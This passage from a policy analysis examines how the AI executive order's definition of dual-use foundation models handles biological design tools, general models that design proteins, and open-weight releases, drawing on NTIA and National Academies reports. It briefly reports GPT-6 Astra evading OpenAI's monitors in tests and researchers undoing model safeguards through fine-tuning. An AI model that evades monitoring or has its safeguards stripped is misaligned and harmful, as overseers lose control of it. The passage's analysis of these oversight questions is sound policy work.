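The main argument that the exclusion did little damage is that a design alone harms nobody. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone must still make and test an AI-generated design. This takes a laboratory and trained staff, so few people could misuse these models.

Having few users doesn't make a tool safe if it greatly increases the harm each of them can do. In the earlier formula for added harm, a model changed only the chance of success, from *q*₀ to *q*₁. If a tool also changes the harm from one success, from *H*₀ to *H*₁, the harm it adds over *N* attempts a year is

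*N* × (*q*₁*H*₁ − *q*₀*H*₀)

In the earlier example, 50 attackers' chance of success rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. If they are novices using a chatbot and one success kills 1,000 people, expected deaths rise from 5 a year to 50. A design tool might be usable by only five expert groups, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success with or without it. If the tool raises the deaths from one success from 1,000 to 100,000, expected deaths rise from 5 a year to 500. These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on whether design tools can increase the harm that much.

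The order commissioned a study that bears on this. Section 4.4 called for research on AI and biological risk, and the Defense Department asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to do it. The committee behind the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed what AI tools could add to three kinds of work:

- **Designing toxins and other simple molecules.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local.
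- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools might predict some relevant features, but the data was too thin for them to do it well.
- **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee also found that AI didn't necessarily make it easier to produce a design physically, though automated laboratories might change that.

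On this evidence, design tools in 2025 increased the worst harm possible from poisons but not from pandemics. That is reassuring by the committee's standard of epidemic-scale harm. Section 3(k) sets a lower standard, since a weapon that kills hundreds in one city is surely a serious risk to public safety.

To control biological risks, the drafters relied partly on companies that make custom DNA to screen requests for dangerous sequences. The excluded tools could make this screening less effective. The committee warned that a toxin designed with AI may get past it, and the Congressional Research Service cites a similar warning from NIST about new DNA sequences.

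Progress since then has been uneven. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that experts saw a period of refinement and no fundamental shift. Large biology models still did badly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, which is close to the committee's second task. But researchers using RFdiffusion had designed proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do.

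The committee's third finding has become outdated faster. The New York Times (2026) reported that by August 2026 scientists had used AI to make viruses not found in nature. Evo's developers had voluntarily excluded dangerous viruses from its training data. A new National Institutes of Health policy would bar experiments that make biological agents more harmful, but it generally allows research done only on a computer.

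Few other developers are as careful. In Epoch AI's newer database, only 3% of models reported a risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities before release. Apart from the leading chatbots, only 1.4% had any documented safeguards. Many of the rest are probably harmless, such as a program that predicts how a drug binds to one protein, but officials can't tell which ones if nobody has checked.

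Leaving out specialised biology models was therefore a gap, though a modest one in 2023. The evidence justified asking developers of the largest such models for a report, but not requiring licences. The 10^23 threshold would have required those reports if it applied independently of the definition.

### Data as an earlier warning

Compute seems to be a poor guide to danger in biology, which is a more serious problem for the biology threshold than its loopholes. Epoch AI's newer report finds that data quality and availability limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. According to NTI, purpose-built tools still outperform large biology models at specific tasks. A threshold that covers only the largest training runs may therefore miss the tools that are best at a dangerous task.

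Lowering the figure until it covered everything would be a bad solution. If each report cost $100,000, reports on 1,196 models would cost about $120 million, much of it from university research budgets. If timely warning of a dangerous model is worth $1 billion, as in the earlier examples, the reports would be worth their cost only if there were at least about a one-in-eight chance that the group includes a dangerous model and the reports reveal it.

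The National Academies committee instead recommended monitoring data through an "if-then" strategy, in which the appearance of a certain dataset prompts officials to look for a certain ability. For example, if researchers find clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of the diseases they cause, officials should test whether models trained on those links can design more virulent viruses.

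A reporting rule could use the same idea by covering any model trained on substantial data about dangerous pathogens, whatever its size. This might be manageable, since 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data in Epoch AI's database used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Reports on 38 models would cost about $3.8 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of finding a dangerous one is at least 1 in 260. Most of these models probably serve vaccine research or disease tracking, so requiring reports on them would be much more suitable than restricting them.

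A rule based on training data would work only if developers disclosed that data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 article on governing biology models, points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model may have learned from proprietary or state-controlled datasets. The rule would also miss a general-purpose model that learned the relevant biology from scientific papers, so it could only supplement the other tests.

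### General models that design proteins

In 2023 the conditions on breadth separated two fairly distinct kinds of model, chatbots that discussed biology and specialised tools that did biological design. By 2026 some models did both.

An early intermediate case was GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI made by further training a scaled-down version of its general-purpose GPT-4o, mostly on protein data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes predictable gains from larger models and datasets, as with ordinary language models. Under the order, it would be hard to decide whether the model's training data was "primarily" biological. The lower threshold would apply if only the later training counted, but probably not if GPT-4o's original training on text counted too.

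General chatbots can also operate the specialised tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology questions turned off, the model was very good at running protein-design workflows and could reproduce published biological AI tools. This weakens the argument that the tools are safe because few people know how to use them, at least for the computer-based part of the work.

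In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes how a model designed a small protein meant to bind to a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

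Laboratory tests gave mixed results. In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a rate of 19%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it does not suggest that the general model outperformed the specialised one.

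The second round tested the redesign of existing antibodies and similar molecules, which is easier than designing them from scratch. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned pieces of antibody drugs, 179 (66%) still bound.

OpenAI's newest internal model may be better still. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, 43.7% of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI had not yet confirmed the internal model's result in a laboratory, and it warned in its paper on GPT-4b micro that computer tests of protein models often give little information about their practical use.

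None of this shows that GPT-6 can design a weapon. Binding to a target is the basis of many medicines, and a harmful protein would also have to survive in the body and reach the right cells. But companies now test general models on specialised biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can invent new methods for predicting things like protein stability and how viruses interact with bacteria. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a version of GPT for the life sciences, lists a test about how coronaviruses enter cells.

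The conditions on breadth therefore exclude less of the danger than they did in 2023, because a general model that can design proteins easily meets them. Its developer would have to consider that skill under the capability clause, as it does hacking. The specialised programs that supplied GPT-6.2's sequences and chose its candidates would still be outside the definition, so testers who examined the general model without those programs would underestimate what a user could do with them together.

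## Open-weight models

Evo 2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 are all free to download. This doesn't affect whether they are dual-use foundation models, because section 3(k) has no condition about how a developer releases a model. Its closest provision is the sentence on technical safeguards, which applies equally to models offered through a website and models that anyone can download. The order doesn't exempt open models from reporting either, as Narayanan and colleagues pointed out the day after Biden signed it.

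Section 4.6 dealt with release separately, by ordering a study. It took the class from section 3(k) and added the condition that the weights be "widely available". If O stands for the models that meet this condition, the study covered

B ∩ S ∩ P ∩ W ∩ K ∩ O

Any model outside the definition, whether because of its size or its narrow range of uses, was therefore outside the study too.

The order didn't say how many people must have the weights before they are widely available. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the study, requested public comments in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). One question was whether to set a number, such as 10,000 or 1 million recipients. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model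 Weights* (2024), sets no number. It covers weights that a developer has released openly to the public, so weights that a company shares with 50 vetted laboratories wouldn't count.

### What publishing the weights changes

Once the weights are public, anyone can alter the model or run it on their own machines. A hospital can then use it without sending patient records to another company, but nobody can watch for misuse. The developer also can't see who uses the model or take it back. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. Even if a website such as Hugging Face deletes a model, people with copies can keep sharing them.

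Users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, cites an experiment in which researchers largely undid the safeguards of two models by fine-tuning them on fewer than 100 harmful examples. The models were Llama 2, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could alter only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

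The bigger difference is that the developer of an open model can't change its filters or block a user after someone misuses it. By contrast, Microsoft changed its filters when people used one of its tools to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, and the voice company ElevenLabs blocked a user who had imitated Joe Biden's voice in automated phone calls.

The order's size floor exempts small models, which are the hardest to control after release. Large models usually run in commercial data centres, so NTIA expects legal demands to remove them to work better than demands to remove small ones. Small models can run on laptops, and nobody can send a removal demand to thousands of unknown owners.

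Publishing weights also has benefits that a rule could eliminate. One study cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology tested whether language models judge people differently when they write in African American English. The researchers couldn't run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI's service provided probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens. With an open model, they could see the probability of every possible next token.

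### Would the definition burden open developers?

Several groups that favour openness or light regulation answered NTIA's request for comments in March 2024. They all feared that the government would burden open developers because of risks nobody had demonstrated, but they made quite different points about the definition.

Stout, writing for the International Center for Law & Economics, was the only one of them to attack the wording. He called the example about evading human control a loophole. He also warned that reporting would discourage open-source work and that companies might keep projects secret until they were well advanced. He asked how a start-up developer in a garage could commit to open source if tools like TensorFlow and PyTorch fell under the order.

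TensorFlow and PyTorch would not have qualified, because they are libraries of code for building models and don't contain tens of billions of trained parameters. A sophisticated program for statistical analysis would normally be too small and too narrow in use to qualify, although Stout also argued that almost any such program could, given how broadly the order defines AI.

The compute trigger answers the worry about reporting even better. According to Narayanan and colleagues, every open model released by October 2023 fell well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Llama 3 70B, released the following April, used a sixteenth of the threshold. Reaching it would have required about $70 million in computing, which small developers could not afford.

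The fear makes more sense as a prediction about later laws. Narayanan and colleagues thought the reporting system might lead to licensing or liability. A law that made developers responsible for everything people did with their models could amount to a ban on publishing weights, since the developer of an open model can't control how people use it.

Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, objected to any legal line between open and closed models on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology. They pointed out that openness comes in degrees. For example, Meta's licence for Llama forbids uses such as spam, while Mistral's standard licence has no such limits. They had no complaint about the clauses of the definition in section 3(k), which doesn't draw that line. Their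 objection applies only to section 4.6, which asked for a study.

Chilson and Whitehair would regulate harmful uses instead. They compare AI models to electricity. Governments have rules for electricians and appliances, and don't expect power stations to prevent house fires. Regulating uses works well for a lender that uses AI to discriminate, which is illegal whatever model the lender uses. It works badly for the dangers in the capability clause, because prosecuting someone after a biological attack doesn't undo the attack. Models also differ in how dangerous they are, since one may be able to help make a weapon and another may not, whereas electricity is equally dangerous whichever power station it comes from.

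The Center for Democracy & Technology also proposed no change to the wording, but thought there was little evidence for the listed dangers. It traced the example about evading human control to an influential paper on regulating advanced AI, which had acknowledged that it was "unclear whether models will trend in that direction". NTIA agreed that this risk was "as-yet speculative" and said it could not yet discuss it in depth. That assessment was fair in 2024, but is much less so now that GPT-6 Astra has sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests where it was told to try.

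Both groups also raised a First Amendment problem. In the 1990s, federal courts held that the source code of encryption software was protected speech. Chilson and Whitehair think the same applies to model weights. They compare weights to the roll of a player piano, which carries music even though only a machine reads it. The Center for Democracy & Technology is less certain, because the courts relied partly on programmers' ability to read source code, and no one can read weights.

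If courts did protect weights, the choice of definition would matter more. The Center for Democracy & Technology advises that a rule is more likely to survive if it narrowly targets a demonstrated danger. It gives the number of training operations as an example of a feature that doesn't clearly match any specific risk. On that reasoning, the capability clause would be easier to defend in court than the size floor or the compute trigger.

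### How NTIA applied the definition

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. In the report, NTIA used "foundation model" to mean "dual-use foundation model", but acknowledged that AI researchers use the shorter term without requiring a minimum size and that some foundation models have no dual-use abilities.

This shorthand left out the capability clause. NTIA called Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model without showing that it was good at anything dangerous. In the same report, the agency concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. If that was right, Mixtral couldn't have qualified through the order's weapons example. It might have qualified through the cyberattack example, but NTIA was unsure how much open models added to that risk.

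On a strict reading of the definition, the class of models that NTIA had to study may have been empty in 2024. NTIA instead studied large open models in general, which was far more useful to the President than a report on an empty class. But this choice also bears out the worry that officials would ignore the capability clause and classify models by size.

The body of NTIA's report sets the minimum at 10 billion parameters, although its glossary only repeats the order's "tens of billions". NTIA listed as a limitation of its work that many highly capable open models were smaller than this. It also thought the number of parameters needed for advanced abilities might steadily fall.

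In the clearest example, people were already using open image generators to make realistic sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA found that these models had well under 10 billion parameters, and it knew of no open text-to-image model above that size. It had to base its discussion of social harms partly on models outside the definition.

The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same point about other dangers. The first Evo, which generated DNA sequences, had only 7 billion parameters, and criminals had built a hacking chatbot called WormGPT on GPT-J, a small open model. Critics of the size floor thought the definition should include dangerous small models, but the group concluded that large models should be left alone, since restricting them achieves little while small ones that do equal harm keep circulating.

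Each conclusion suits a different kind of policy. A study can include small models at no cost to their developers, so the size floor served no good purpose there. A ban on publishing large models would be expensive, and it would be less effective if small models could do the same damage.

Lowering the parameter floor might not have brought the image generators under the definition. They would still have to be applicable across a wide range of contexts, which is doubtful for programs that only make pictures. Officials would also have to decide that terrible harm to individual victims was a serious risk to public safety, although all the order's examples involve large-scale harm. NTIA discussed the generators regardless and wanted biological design tools "of any scale" considered alongside the large models, so the floor limited the study less than its wording suggests.

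The table compares the definition's strict wording with NTIA's practice for the four open reference models. Only Gemma 7B had been released before NTIA's comment period closed, so the other three entries show how NTIA's approach would apply to later models.

| Model | Meets the definition, read strictly? | Counts as NTIA used the term? | Would its developer have had to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
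| Gemma 7B | No, too small | No, too small | No, too little compute |
| Llama 3 70B | Probably not, on ability | Yes | No, too little compute |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Probably not, on ability | Yes | No, too little compute and a Chinese developer |
| Evo 2 (larger version) | Probably not, too narrow | Unclear, but relevant as a biological design tool | Under the order's biology figure, perhaps; under the proposed rule, no |

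### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what is already available. Let *A* be everything an attacker can already use, including textbooks, search engines, closed models and the open models already published. If *R*(*A*) is the risk with those tools, the marginal risk of publishing a new model *m* is

*R*(*A* together with *m*) − *R*(*A*)

Suppose the chance of a successful attack in a given year is 1% now and would be 1.1% after the release. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, even if every attacker switches to the new model.

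NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater when the weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, and from AI models outside the definition.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

The evidence in 2024 was mostly reassuring. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model. The study found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test with GPT-4 and found improvements too small to be statistically significant. Such tests can miss a modest effect. The Center also knew of no comparable public research on chemical or nuclear weapons.

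NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. That conclusion was sound for the models of 2024, but it isn't an argument against a reporting requirement, which takes much less evidence to justify.

Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether a single release matters, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Each model becomes part of *A* once it is public. If ten releases in a row each add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance of an attack doubles from 1% to 2%, although no single release looked important. NTIA warned that its approach did not justify publishing an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones existed, but its conditions include no way to add up the increases.

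NTIA's comparison with models outside the definition leaves out harms that models both inside and outside it can do. If a 7-billion-parameter model can do the same harm as a 70-billion-parameter model, the harm doesn't count as marginal for the larger model, and the smaller one is outside the study. Large models therefore appear safer as small models become more dangerous. A lower size floor, or none, would have fixed this.

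NTIA mainly recommended monitoring. It wanted the government to test leading closed models, because open models tend to match them within months or years, and to track that delay, which it called the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work only if officials act before an open model catches up. The delay may be short. Epoch AI's estimates put the best models that can run on a home computer about 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and a federal rule can take longer.

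By this method, the 2024 finding is out of date. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known weapons, and OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its critical level for cyberattacks. Both models are closed, and their abilities are the kind of early warning NTIA wanted officials to look for. These abilities don't prove that publishing a particular model would be dangerous, but NTIA's report is no longer good evidence that open weights add little risk in 2026.

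### Open models from other countries

American restrictions also do little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models, because the risks then persist, as NTIA warned. This was already a practical problem in March 2024, when the Center for Democracy & Technology looked at a Hugging Face ranking of open models. Of those it listed with more than 35 billion parameters, only Llama 2 was American.

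| Model on the 2024 list | Country of developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion |
| Qwen | China | 72 billion |
| Llama 2 | United States | 70 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | 67 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | France | 46.7 billion |

The list shows where large open models came from but doesn't rank them by quality. NTIA still thought that year that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and it worried that foreign armed forces would build on those American models.

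The position has since reversed, and the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. DeepSeek-V3, an early sign of the change, had ten times as many parameters as the DeepSeek model on the 2024 list and, by DeepSeek's account, rivalled the best closed models. Chinese models now also affect the marginal risk of American releases. When OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, it used DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could already download, as one of its comparisons.

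The rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have applied only to Americans and people in the United States. The order reached beyond them in one respect, because cloud companies would have to tell the government when a foreign customer tried to buy enough computing to train a large model, as Narayanan and colleagues noted. Those reports might reveal a Chinese company renting American computers, but not one training a model on its own machines in China.

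No change to the definition could have solved this. DeepSeek-V3 easily passes the size floor and has the required wide range of uses. But even if it also met the capability clause and Commerce had lowered the compute trigger far enough to include it, the United States couldn't have forced its developer to report.

Officials can examine an open model without a report from its developer by downloading the weights, removing the safeguards and testing what the model can do. A better definition would have helped them choose which models to test, wherever their developers were based. It would have had no minimum model size and would have set a published capability threshold for each danger. Officials can't test downloaded weights before a model is released, so for early warning they would have to rely on the closed models that open ones are likely to match.

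The order could have required American developers to give that warning. The requirement would fit best in the reporting duty, not the definition, because publishing a model doesn't change its abilities. A company may also wait until training ends to decide whether to publish, and a thief may publish a model that its developer meant to keep closed. The order could have left release out of section 3(k) and required companies to give notice before publishing the weights of any model that met the capability clause, whatever its training compute. It did require companies to report how they protected their weights, but not whether they planned to publish them.

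Such a notice would carry some legal risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that courts may treat compulsory disclosure before publication as an informal attempt to block speech, although the need to warn the government of a serious danger might justify it. A notice that gave officials no veto would be easier to defend than a licence. It would also put American companies at less of a disadvantage to Chinese competitors, who could publish without notifying the US government. Filing a report wouldn't set a company back far, whereas a ban on publishing would stop it from competing.
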